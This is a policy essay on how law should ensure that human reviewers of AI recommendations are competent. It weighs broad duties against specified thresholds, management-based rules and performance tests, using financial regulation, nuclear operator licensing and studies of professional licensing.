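Black argues that principles need much more than good drafting. They work fully only if regulators and firms deal with each other closely and trust each other, and if firms want to do more than the minimum. Regulators must also communicate their goals clearly and enforce predictably, and litigation must be kept under some restraint. Even then, she expects seven paradoxes. The right-hand column gives examples of how they apply to overseers.

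| Paradox | What Black expects | What could happen with AI overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | General words acquire specific meanings that some people don't know about. | Inspectors come to expect ten hours of training, but only some employers hear of it. |
| Communication | Plain language conveys the purpose, but a flood of guidance obscures it, and lawyers read it differently from regulators. | A personnel manager searches officials' speeches for hints about "necessary competence". |
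| Compliance | Firms may choose their own methods, but uncertainty makes them cautious and alike. | Every employer buys the same half-day course from the same consultants. |
| Enforcement | Principles need enforcement to be credible, but harsh enforcement makes firms demand detailed rules. | After two large fines, employers ask for a fixed number of hours. |
| Internal management | Strong compliance teams gain influence, while weak ones become overloaded. | One compliance officer has to decide what makes a radiologist competent to check an AI. |
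| Ethics | Principles encourage firms to ask what is right, but also to treat breaking them as a risk to manage. | An employer weighs the price of better training against the likely fine. |
| Trust | Principles can build trust, but cannot work without it. | An employer hides poor test results that it should discuss with the regulator. |

The compliance paradox is the most damaging to the case made so far, because it implies that employers may not use their knowledge of the job even when the law lets them. Black saw signs of it in the FSA's "Treating Customers Fairly" programme, which let firms devise their own systems for meeting six goals. Consultants sold firms broadly similar systems, and she mentions anecdotal reports of an "arms race" to buy the latest and most expensive ones. She had no detailed research on how firms carried out the programme, so the paradox is plausible and has some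 observations to support it.

The evidence that compliance teams may struggle is slightly firmer. Black cites a survey by the accountancy firm PwC in which 30% of financial institutions called their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance a significant hurdle. These were regulated firms with specialist departments. Many organisations that use AI have none, so a broad duty to judge competence could strain them more.

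After the financial crisis, Black (2010) wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the reputation of the principles-based approach had taken "a severe battering", but that detailed rules "did not fare much better". The crisis therefore does little to settle which approach is better, though it undermines any claim that principles are enough by themselves.

### Who knows what good oversight looks like?

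Much of the case for broad duties depends on people agreeing, at least roughly, on what the words mean. Black argues that a rule's certainty comes from a shared understanding among regulators, firms and tribunals, and cannot be judged from its text. For example, the rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify how much of a company's share capital had to be available to the public, but people who worked in that market knew the exchange expected at least 10%. Breedon makes a similar point about solicitors, most of whom have an intuitive sense of acceptable conduct, but adds that such a shared sense may be limited in AI.

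Nobody has yet developed an equivalent understanding of "necessary competence" for AI overseers, and the EU duty that uses the phrase has no enforcement record. British finance offers a better test of broad duties because firms there have worked under principles for decades. Even so, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but struggled to understand how existing rules applied in new situations.

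In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on matters including how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. Experienced firms and their regulator had not settled this question of competence.

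The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* reports that industry witnesses told the committee the lack of clarity was having a "chilling effect on high-end AI adoption". This fits Black's prediction that uncertainty makes firms cautious. But the testimony comes from an interested party and concerns how much firms adopt AI, not how well they oversee it.

The FCA responded by trying to build a shared understanding. In June 2026 it was surveying firms about what was working and where they wanted more clarity, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). On 19 October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing programmes. In November it added expectations for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in *Our approach to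 Agentic AI* (2026). The Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effects on retail finance done for the FCA, called the principles-based framework a "credible foundation", as the law firm HSF Kramer notes.

Examples like these can show what broad words mean without fixing a number of hours. *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a response from the financial industry body TheCityUK, reports that some members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted further clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. But if inspectors start to treat the examples as requirements, the broad duty will become a set of detailed rules that no legislature wrote.

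Collecting examples from firms also works only if the firms know which of their practices are good. A bank may report that its reviewers completed a course and felt more confident afterwards, but it won't know whether they catch more mistakes unless it has tested them on cases with known errors. Without such tests, the regulator may recommend whatever practices are common or well documented.

The FCA seems able to find bad practice. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect action over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. The regulator also plans to use AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. That should help it notice a bank whose reviewers never override the AI, but not judge whether they should have. The FCA's own staff would also need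 to be competent to oversee the AI it uses.

Rathi also said that the FCA would intervene in "egregious failures that are not dealt with", according to BCLP. This may be a sensible use of limited staff, but it puts little pressure on an employer whose overseers are mediocre.

Not knowing much about good oversight would weaken a specified threshold too, because whoever sets a pass mark or a number of hours needs some idea of what makes a good reviewer. Breedon doubts that people in AI share a sense of good conduct, but still thinks principles may be the "least worst option available". Under a broad duty, each employer relies on its own guess about what makes a good reviewer. Until somebody compares those guesses with how well the reviewers catch errors, a regulator has little basis for preferring one guess to another.

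## The case for specified thresholds

Supporters of specified thresholds would rather have a public body publish one guess about what makes a good overseer, and revise it openly, than leave each employer to guess. They think even a mediocre requirement that anyone can read and check protects people better than an ideal one that each employer interprets for itself.

### Checking before anyone is harmed

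Under a broad duty, questions about a reviewer's competence tend to arise after something has gone wrong. The FSA could punish Citigroup without a specific rule, but only once the trades had disrupted the markets. A family that loses its housing support in March gets little help from an authority's finding the following year that the caseworker lacked the "necessary competence".

With a threshold, an inspector can check compliance on the first day. If the caseworker hasn't passed the test or finished the required 20 hours, the office has broken the law, even if that person hasn't reviewed any claims yet. The inspector doesn't need expertise in housing benefit and doesn't have to know which recommendations were wrong. Inspectors can also visit early under a broad duty, but they have to argue with the employer about what is necessary, and an employer with good lawyers may win.

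The early check establishes only that the reviewer meets the threshold. If the threshold is a law degree, the inspector will approve Reviewer B, who has one but misses nine errors in ten, as quickly as a graduate who catches most of them. The value of checking early therefore depends on how well the threshold predicts skill, and most of the evidence on that comes from the licensed professions.

### Competition and refusal

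Suppose two outsourcing companies bid to review AI recommendations for a city council, and one gives each reviewer 20 hours of training while the other gives 2. At €30 an hour in wages, the more careful company spends €540 more per reviewer. The council can compare the prices but can't easily see how many errors each company's reviewers will miss. The claimants who will suffer from those errors have no say in the contract, so the careful company must cut its training or lose work.

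A broad duty binds both companies, but each can claim that its own training is adequate, and price competition favours the interpretation that costs least to meet. A legal minimum of 20 hours stops them from undercutting each other with shorter training, but either could still save money by buying a poor 20-hour video. A required pass mark is harder to meet with poor training, provided the company doesn't write and mark its own test.

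Thresholds can also help overseers. Suppose a manager assigns a caseworker to supervise a new fraud-detection system that she doesn't understand. Under a broad duty, she can object that she doesn't feel competent, but the manager has to judge what competence means and can answer that she'll be fine. If the law requires her to pass a test on that system first, she and her union can point out that she hasn't passed it. She has good reason to want this protection, since Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for other people's failures.

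A specified threshold helps an overseer refuse a system she isn't competent to oversee only if the law also protects her from dismissal for refusing. A certificate can even count against her, because once she has passed a general course, she will find it harder to argue that she is unfit to oversee whatever system her office buys next.

### Knowing what the law requires

A recruitment agency with six staff that uses AI to rank job applicants will have to decide what "necessary competence" means. It has no compliance department, so it can pay a lawyer, copy a larger firm or guess. If the law instead required a particular two-day course, the owner could look it up, price it and schedule it. Even the European Commission complained that the old AI literacy duty was "unspecified".

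The expense of legal advice can also reduce compliance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. An agency that can't afford to find out may carry on as before, or buy far more training than it needs.

Financial firms have legal departments, but their advisers also complain of uncertainty. Davidson (January 2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts wanted the FCA to fill gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against senior managers personally if they fail to take the steps they could reasonably be expected to take to prevent breaches in their part of the business. A manager can't work out from the word "reasonably"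 how well they must understand a credit-scoring model. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators have acknowledged that firms need greater clarity about how existing rules apply to AI.

In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. A month later David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, complained in Investment Week that they shed "little light on regulatory expectations" (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Latham & Watkins, writing in LawFuel, found them more useful and advised firms to map their uses of AI against the examples and be ready to produce evidence. Both views may be right, because a bank can learn from examples of good and poor practice without learning where the line between them falls.

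Some stakeholders objected that it was unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they did not fully understand. The FCA has held its position, replying that it is reasonable to expect senior managers to have that understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). On 24 November, six days after Rundle's article, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that the regulator had reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. The reminder, which was not a direct reply to Rundle, addresses who is responsible but not his question of what the responsible person has to do.

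Most of the people complaining are lawyers who advise financial firms, and their clients would benefit from a safe harbour, a fixed requirement that protects anyone who has met it. A compulsory one-day AI course for senior managers might provide one, but it would also give a defence to a manager who had ignored a rising error rate for six months. The complaints are decent evidence that a broad duty is expensive to interpret, but they don't show that a threshold would make managers better at the job.

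### When specifying pays

Kaplow offers a way to decide when that expense justifies a more specific law. He distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is set before anyone drives, while a ban on "excessive" speed leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. In his terms, a specified threshold is a rule and a broad duty is a standard.

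A rule usually costs more to write, because someone has to do the research and settle on a number. A standard usually costs more to use, because every employer has to work out what it means, and so does every inspector or judge who applies it. On these costs alone, specifying in advance pays when

extra drafting cost < saving per case × number of cases

It makes sense to research a question once if thousands of employers would otherwise each have to answer it, but not if it will come up only twice.

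As an invented example, suppose a threshold for overseers costs an extra €2 million to draft, including research and consultation. If it covers 2,000 overseers and saves €400 per overseer per year in legal advice, disputes and inspectors' time, the total saving is €0.8 million a year.

| How long the threshold lasts | Total saving | Saving minus drafting cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €0.8 million | −€1.2 million |
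| 2.5 years | €2 million | 0 |
| 5 years | €4 million | +€2 million |

On these figures, the FCA's argument about how fast AI changes is decisive against a threshold that becomes obsolete within a year, but not against one that lasts ten years. The same calculation shows why tailoring thresholds to each job is expensive. A separate threshold for 500 radiologists that also cost €2 million to draft would save only €0.2 million a year, so it would take ten years to pay for itself.

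Employers differ widely around the average of €400. A €4,000 legal opinion costs €10 per reviewer for a bank with 400 reviewers, and €2,000 per reviewer for a recruitment agency with two. Specifying a threshold is therefore most useful where many small organisations face the same question. It is less useful if the regulator publishes good guidance or a court decides an early case, because employers can then look up the answer without a new rule.

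### The cost of choosing the wrong people

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, including decisions about who may review. If the threshold leads employers to appoint worse reviewers than they otherwise would, and the extra mistakes cost €300 per overseer per year, the net saving drops to €100 per overseer per year and the threshold takes ten years to break even. If the extra mistakes cost €400 or more, the threshold never breaks even. But employers may also choose badly without a threshold. If the threshold prevented €600 worth of mistakes per overseer per year, the total gain would be €1,000 per overseer per year, and the threshold would recover its drafting cost in one year.

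These amounts are small compared with the difference between a good reviewer and a bad one. On 1,000 claims, Reviewer A catches 35 more errors than Reviewer B but also overturns 171 more good recommendations. If a missed error costs €300 and a wrong override costs €30, employing A instead of B is worth €10,500 − €5,130 = €5,370. The gain from this single batch exceeds 13 years of the €400 annual saving. Legal costs are much easier to estimate than the costs of reviewers' mistakes, but the mistakes could easily determine which approach is better.

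Critics expect thresholds to do badly here because a degree requirement turns away A and admits B. Kaplow would reply that this criticism confuses whether the law gets its content before or after people act with how detailed that content is. A degree requirement leads to so many mistakes because it is crude, and an inspector who enforced a broad duty by asking whether each reviewer had a degree would make the same ones. It would be fairer to compare a detailed threshold, such as a pass mark on a test of claims from the system in use, with an equally detailed judgement by an inspector.

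 Detail has a price, though, because a detailed threshold costs more to draft and probably goes out of date sooner.

### Proof before the system goes live

Ben Green makes a different argument for settling the question of competence early. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. One of the two flaws he found is that, on the available evidence, people can't do what the policies require. For example, training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

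The other flaw, which follows from this, is that a requirement for human oversight can legitimise a faulty system by making it look safe. When critics object that a welfare agency's AI misreads payslips, the agency can answer that a caseworker checks every recommendation. If the caseworker can't spot the misreadings, claimants are no safer, but the agency can deflect criticism and blame the caseworker when payments go wrong. The oversight duty may then do more harm than good, because without it the agency might not have dared to use the system at all.

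The policies Green criticised are still being proposed. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the case. Where the evidence doesn't exist, Green wants agencies to gather it in stages, first through laboratory tests on laypeople, then through tests on practitioners, and finally by monitoring after adoption. For the claims system, the agency could give volunteers past claims with known errors, then give caseworkers the same task. The early stage is cheap and could expose a hopeless design before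 the agency takes any caseworkers away from their jobs.

The tests would have to resemble the real work. Green pointed out that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A caseworker who catches 80% of errors with ten minutes per file may catch far fewer with two.

An agency could reasonably object that its current process never had to pass such a test. If unaided caseworkers get 10% of claims wrong, and the AI with a mediocre reviewer gets 5% wrong, insisting on excellent oversight would keep the worse process in place. The evidence should therefore compare the new arrangement with the one it replaces. Someone still has to decide what level of performance is acceptable.

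Green's argument supports requiring proof of ability in advance, which is very different from requiring a diploma. A credential could even worsen the second flaw, since "a certified overseer checks every decision" sounds more reassuring than "a caseworker checks every decision", even if the certified overseer catches no more errors. Requiring credentials also assumes that some people can do the job and that the law only has to identify them. Testing people on the actual task might show that nobody can, in which case the agency should redesign the system or not use it. A diploma requirement could never reveal this, because the agency could always find someone with a diploma.

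## The case for testing performance or regulating the training system

A legislator who dislikes both broad duties and diploma requirements has other options. The law can start with a broad duty and become more specific as people learn what good oversight looks like. It can require each organisation to run a system for selecting, training and checking its overseers. Or it can set a performance test and let each organisation decide how to get its overseers to pass. These options differ in what the law specifies and when, and a regulator can combine them, as American nuclear regulation does.

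### Starting broad and specifying later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* for making the law more specific over time. They are writing about frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. They think the right degree of specificity can vary between requirements and change over time.

"From Principles to Rules" makes three recommendations. First, policymakers should initially require developers to follow high-level principles, except where a specific rule is already possible, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models. As good practice emerges, more of the principles should become rules. Second, regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers comply. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by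 evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Third, governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise so that they can eventually judge safety cases without outside help.

The broad wording therefore depends on close supervision. If a country adopted the principles without the supervision, its law would be vague and nobody could tell whether a company had complied.

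Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions about frontier AI. The right-hand column covers whether each one also holds for ordinary deployers, such as a welfare office or a six-person recruitment agency.

| Assumption about frontier AI | Does it hold for ordinary deployers? |
|---|---|
| A. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly. | Partly. A new model may misread different payslips, but wrongly refusing a benefit is a familiar harm. |
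| B. Many safety practices are still new. | Yes. There is no established way to train AI overseers. |
| C. Developers are best placed to invent better practices. | Rarely. A large bank could run experiments on its reviewers, but a small agency could not. Universities and AI providers could do it for them. |
| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. | Yes. A company that competes on price gains by cutting training. |
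| E. Regulators lack expertise and information. | Yes for AI, but less so for the work itself. A benefits regulator knows benefits law. |
| F. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. | Doubtful. Judging three companies may be easier than writing a rule, but judging 10,000 probably isn't. |
| G. Companies can cope with legal uncertainty. | Only the large ones can. |

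Assumptions C, F and G most strongly support leaving the details to companies, but they fit ordinary deployers worst. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of their assumptions is contested. Assumption D could support either approach, because a company that can't be trusted with discretion may also game detailed rules.

They also say rules might be preferable when adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can put them into words, people outside the companies can innovate about as well as those inside, and legal certainty is a key aim. The last two conditions seem to hold for deployers, but the first does not yet.

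This suggests a different version of gradual tightening for deployers, in which a public body pays for trials of overseer training and then specifies what worked, because small agencies can't be expected to find that out themselves. Schuett and colleagues would not extend their own supervision-heavy regime to most AI companies, and they want a "less onerous approach" for systems with smaller and better understood risks.

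### Requiring a system for competence

A regulator that doesn't know what the training should contain can still require employers to work it out. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation* when this is sensible. If the regulator can measure results easily, it can require a result. If organisations are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe an action. Management-based rules like this are best justified when neither condition holds, provided the regulator can tell a serious plan from an empty one and penalise organisations whose plans are empty.

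AI deployers differ, but how hard their results are to measure depends on the job. A regulator can't easily find out which of 100,000 benefit decisions were wrong, but it can test a caseworker on 200 claims with known errors. Coglianese and Lazer allow "well-correlated proxies" to stand in for results, so a good test would weaken the case for regulating only the training system. A test is much harder to design for a supervisor who must notice rare and unfamiliar faults, and a management-based rule seems more useful there.

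Coglianese and Lazer also model the organisation's incentives. It first decides whether to make a plan, at a cost of Cp, and then learns M, the net gain or loss from carrying the plan out. P1 is the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 the expected penalty for planning but not following through. The organisation carries out the plan if

M > −P2

and makes a plan in the first place if

E(M) − Cp > −P1

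where E(M) is the payoff it expects from the second stage, allowing for what the regulator may force it to do.

Suppose an outsourcing company can study its reviewers' mistakes for €10,000. It expects to find that they need more time per file, at a net cost of €50,000. If the regulator inspects one company in 20, the fine for ignoring the findings must exceed €1 million to make following them cheaper. The company could still avoid that fine, and save the full €60,000, by never doing the study, so the fine for not studying must exceed €1.2 million. Coglianese and Lazer warn that organisations may not plan at all if a rule only forces them to carry out their plans. Employers could likewise stop testing if they were punished only for ignoring bad results.

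Requiring a plan may be enough when planning reveals changes that save money. A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out, and about 80% of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects. A welfare office might similarly welcome a study that recommended a clearer screen, but it would be less receptive to one that found it needed ten more caseworkers.

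The evidence from American food safety is mixed. Meat and poultry plants must identify where contamination could occur, set limits at critical points, monitor them, correct failures and keep records. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they were used to examining carcasses by sight and smell and typically lacked the expertise to judge a plan for controlling microbes. Similarly, an inspector who can count training certificates may be unable to judge whether a training programme addresses the errors that reviewers miss.

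Even so, the prevalence of Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. The department also set limits for Salmonella and tested for it, so the plans may not have caused the whole decline. The figures are at least consistent with the idea that a flawed plan is better than none.

### Fixing the test and leaving the route open

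With a performance test, nobody has to judge the plan. The welfare office could use lectures, an apprenticeship or careful hiring. Reviewer A, who catches most errors but has no degree, would pass. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) warns that such regulation can work badly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

The main danger for overseers is what The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) calls "teaching to the test", where organisations use their freedom to meet the measure in ways that serve its purpose poorly. An earlier article by the same author, The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), compares this to schools, where critics claim that pupils learn strategies for scoring well instead of gaining deeper knowledge. Outright cheating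 is a separate problem. Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years, and prosecutors charged about a dozen educators in Atlanta over cheating on school tests. These cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is.

Suppose a test contains 40 wrong recommendations, 30 based on a wrong income and 10 on a wrong household size, and reviewers must catch 28. An employer could teach its reviewers to check only the payslips. Someone who caught all 30 income errors would pass without catching any household-size errors. If half the errors in real claims concerned household size, that reviewer would miss half of all errors.

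Another danger is tunnel vision, where a standard measures one goal and people sacrifice others to meet it. American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. An untimed test for caseworkers could have a similar flaw, because it would leave out the time pressure of the job.

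The regulator could make the test harder to game by drawing fresh cases from recent claims, keeping them secret, including every common type of error and setting realistic time limits. An employer could also plant known errors in the ordinary workload, so that reviewers wouldn't know when they were being tested, as long as someone removed any missed errors before they affected a claimant. Someone other than the employer should hold the answers.

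Coglianese concludes that regulators should compare performance standards carefully with the alternatives, not abandon them. People can also cram for a diploma exam, which usually resembles the job less than a test on real claims does.

### How nuclear plants build their training

American nuclear regulators faced a similar choice. In 1984 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a "systems approach to training" instead of specifying plant employees' education, experience and training. The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.120, dates from 1993. According to the NRC's *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel*, it covers nine categories of staff, including shift supervisors, electricians and chemistry technicians. It does not set a number of training hours for any of them.

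The plant must instead follow five steps, which would also work for the welfare office:

1. Analyse the job systematically. The office would list what a reviewer does with a claim, such as comparing the payslips with the income the AI used.
2. Turn the analysis into learning objectives that describe what people should be able to do after training. One objective might be to spot a wrong income figure within five minutes.
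3. Design and deliver the training to meet those objectives.
4. Check during training whether trainees have mastered them.
5. Evaluate and revise the training according to how trained people perform on the job.

A law that required 20 hours of training and nothing else would cover part of the third step, but it would not make the office check whether the training had worked or change it if it hadn't. The nuclear rule also requires plants to revise training when equipment or procedures change, and to keep records for inspectors.

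The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, draft guidance from July 2026, tells inspectors to focus on the outcome of each phase of this process. Existing large reactors can meet the rule through accreditation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. This spares the regulator some work. Coglianese and Lazer see the same advantage in outside auditors generally, but warn that auditors whom firms choose and pay may be more lenient than government inspectors.

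### The operator's licence

The people at a reactor's controls also need individual licences, under 10 CFR Part 55. According to *Operators' Licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, applicants take a written examination that samples 14 subjects, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. Senior operators, who direct the others, are tested on seven more. In the operating test, applicants must show that they can, for example, respond to alarms, control the reactor in an emergency and work as part of the control-room team. The test includes a walk-through of the plant and usually a session on a simulator that must respond as the real plant would.

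The examiners draw the examination's content partly from the plant's own analysis of operators' duties. This makes "teaching to the test" less worrying, because preparing for a test that closely resembles the job also prepares operators for the job. Plants may write the examinations, but the NRC must approve them. When it introduced this arrangement in the late 1990s, the NRC said it would still conduct and grade the simulator and walk-through parts itself.

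A licence lasts six years, covers only one facility and expires if the operator leaves their employer. Similarly limiting AI reviewers to one system would make sense, because the face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues suggests that skill may not carry over between systems.

Power reactor operators must do more than pass an initial test to keep working. They must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. They must also requalify continuously, taking an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification programme, which lasts up to two years. Plants usually administer these tests themselves, but the NRC can do so instead.

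The standard requalification programme includes annual practice for events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a simulator if necessary. Most operators will rarely if ever face these events at work. An AI system's supervisor may also go months without seeing a serious fault, so experience alone may not teach them how to handle one.

Nuclear regulation also shows how requirements can become more precise without a new law. Part 55 refers examiners to separate examination standards, which the NRC can revise. But American nuclear regulation as a whole didn't develop in the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI. By their account, it largely began with concrete rules written by in-house experts, which regulators later modified in light of a more principle-based approach.

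It is hard to say how much this testing adds to safety, because every American power reactor operator needs a licence, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison.

### Who could afford this

The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025) estimates that the licensing rules require 171,299 hours of reporting and record-keeping a year, at a cost of $54.3 million. That averages about $578,000 for each of the 94 respondents, 63 at power plants and 31 at other reactors. The estimate does not include the full cost of training, such as simulators, instructors and operators' time. The federal government spends another $9.1 million, or about $97,000 per respondent.

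Companies that operate reactors can bear this because they are few and mostly large, and an accident could be catastrophic. The NRC reports that the requirements affect no small businesses. These companies also run the same plant for decades, so a simulator and a job analysis stay useful for a long time. AI deployers are far more numerous, many are small, and their systems may change several times a year. Spending $97,000 a year on each of 10,000 deployers would cost a regulator $970 million a year.

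Caseworkers can be tested on past claims, without a replica control room. If two experts, each paid €60 an hour, both spend half an hour on each of 200 claims to establish the right answers, the test set costs €12,000.

| Who uses the test set | Cost per reviewer |
|---|---|
| One office with 400 reviewers | €30 |
| One office with 2 reviewers | €6,000 |
| 1,000 offices with 2 reviewers each | €6 |

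At six minutes per claim, the test would also take each reviewer 20 hours, as long as the course, and cost €600 in wages at €30 an hour. A shorter test might be accurate enough.

Small deployers could afford testing if everyone who used the same AI system shared the test cases. The provider could prepare them, but it has a commercial interest in an easy test, so a regulator or professional body might be a better choice. Shared cases are also more likely to leak and more worth cramming for, so somebody would have to pay for new ones regularly.

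A regulator could also save money by testing individuals only where safety depends heavily on them. The NRC's newer reactor rules, in eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, divide plants into two classes. "Interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants need individually licensed operators. "Self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designs must meet special criteria, follow separate rules for "generally licensed" operators. Plants in both classes must use the systems approach to train other staff.

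On the same principle, a border officer who works alone to confirm face matches might have to pass an individual test, while a recruiter whose colleagues recheck every rejected applicant might need only a decent training programme. A deployer that wanted the lighter requirement would have to show that its other safeguards catch the errors its reviewers miss, so it would still need to measure those errors.

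## Whether licences and examinations produce better practitioners

A legislator who requires a diploma, course or test score assumes that people who meet the requirement will do the job better than those who would have done it without the requirement. AI oversight is too new for researchers to test that assumption. But dentists, teachers, midwives, doctors, financial advisers and pilots have worked under specified thresholds for decades, and researchers have compared their work under different requirements.

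### Screening, learning and deterrence

A licence or examination can improve a workforce by screening out people who would do the job badly and by making candidates learn something useful while they prepare. But it can also deter good people who have easier options, so theory alone can't settle whether a stricter requirement will produce better practitioners.

Angrist and Guryan (2007), in *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, set out a simple model of screening and deterrence. Let w be the pay in the job, v what the applicant could earn elsewhere, p the applicant's chance of passing the test, and c the cost of preparing for it and sitting it. An applicant who is indifferent to risk will take the test only if

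p × (w − v) ≥ c

Suppose the welfare office pays new reviewers €30,000 a year and requires a test that takes €1,000 worth of unpaid study.

| Applicant | Pay elsewhere (v) | Chance of passing (p) | p × (w − v) | Takes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | €24,000 | 20% | €1,200 | Yes |
| Average | €27,000 | 60% | €1,800 | Yes |
| Strong | €29,000 | 90% | €900 | No |

The strong applicant would probably pass but has too little to gain. The office could attract this person by raising the salary to €30,200, which is one reason licensed work tends to cost more. It could also let people study during paid hours. If that cut the cost to €500, all three would take the test. A test that existing staff take at work should therefore deter fewer good people than a licence outsiders must earn at their own expense.

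Angrist and Guryan add that deterring applicants could even help if able people find it much easier to prepare, because the test would then put off mainly the weaker ones. Their model treats ability as fixed, so it leaves out anything people learn while preparing.

Tests also misjudge people. If a good applicant fails through bad luck, the employer has to hire a worse one who passed. Angrist and Guryan found that Praxis II, a widely used American test for teachers, strongly favoured graduates of education schools, although these students were academically weak. A test for AI reviewers could similarly favour people who know the vocabulary of machine learning over people who know housing benefit.

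### Dentists, teachers and tradespeople

Each American state licenses its own dentists, and some make it much harder than others. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, used the dental health of Air Force recruits to test whether stricter licensing helps patients. They classified the states where recruits had lived by how strict their licensing was. According to *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, the strictest states passed fewer than 80% of examination candidates and restricted dentists licensed elsewhere. The most lenient states passed more than 90% and were more open to dentists from other states.

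Stricter licensing had no effect on the recruits' dental health, but it raised prices by 14 to 16% between the most lenient group of states and the strictest. Dentists in strict states also earned 10% more. Kleiner and Kudrle (1992) had earlier found that higher exam failure rates deter people from entering dental practice.

Every dentist studied had a licence, so the comparison can't show what would happen if anyone could practise. Higher prices may also have kept some people away from the dentist, which could cancel out an improvement in dentists' skill. A public office with a fixed budget would face a similar problem. If a strict licence raised reviewers' pay by 15%, an office with 100 reviewers could afford only 87, and each would have 15% more claims to check.

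Angrist and Guryan studied teacher testing using four rounds of a national survey, each covering almost 5,000 school districts. The proportion of states that required new teachers to pass a test rose from about half in 1987–88 to 80% in 1999–2000. This let the researchers compare changes in states that introduced tests with changes in states that did not. Where states required a test of basic skills, starting salaries for teachers with a bachelor's degree were 2.4% higher, or 3.4% after allowing for each state's existing trend. But new teachers did not come from more selective colleges, the main measure of quality. Testing also seemed to reduce the proportion of new teachers who were Hispanic by about 2 percentage points, from a starting level of only about 5%. In an earlier version, Angrist and Guryan (2003) called their results consistent with the view that testing had acted "more as a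 barrier to entry than a quality screen".

The data are consistent with a small improvement, though. About 87% of candidates passed Praxis II in 1997. The colleges they had attended had average scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, about 46 points higher than the colleges of those who failed. Excluding the 13% who failed would therefore raise the average by about 0.13 × 46 ≈ 6 points. Many districts already tested applicants, and state requirements increased the use of tests by only about 50 percentage points, so the expected gain is roughly 3 points. Among teachers with less than four years' experience, the estimated gain from a basic skills test was 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +7, which is too wide to distinguish a gain of 3 points from none.

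Candidates who passed the test had SAT scores 224 points higher than those who failed, so it did separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, but it failed very few people. Raising the pass mark would screen out more weak candidates, but it could also reduce the supply of teachers. Archbridge Institute's *Teacher Shortages* found that tougher tests reduced enrolment in teacher training and the number of new licences, with little evidence that students did better.

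In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where professionals bid for home repair jobs such as painting and renovation. They scored how strictly each state licensed each occupation. Stricter licensing was associated with fewer bids and higher prices, but not with better customer ratings or a greater chance that the customer would use the site again.

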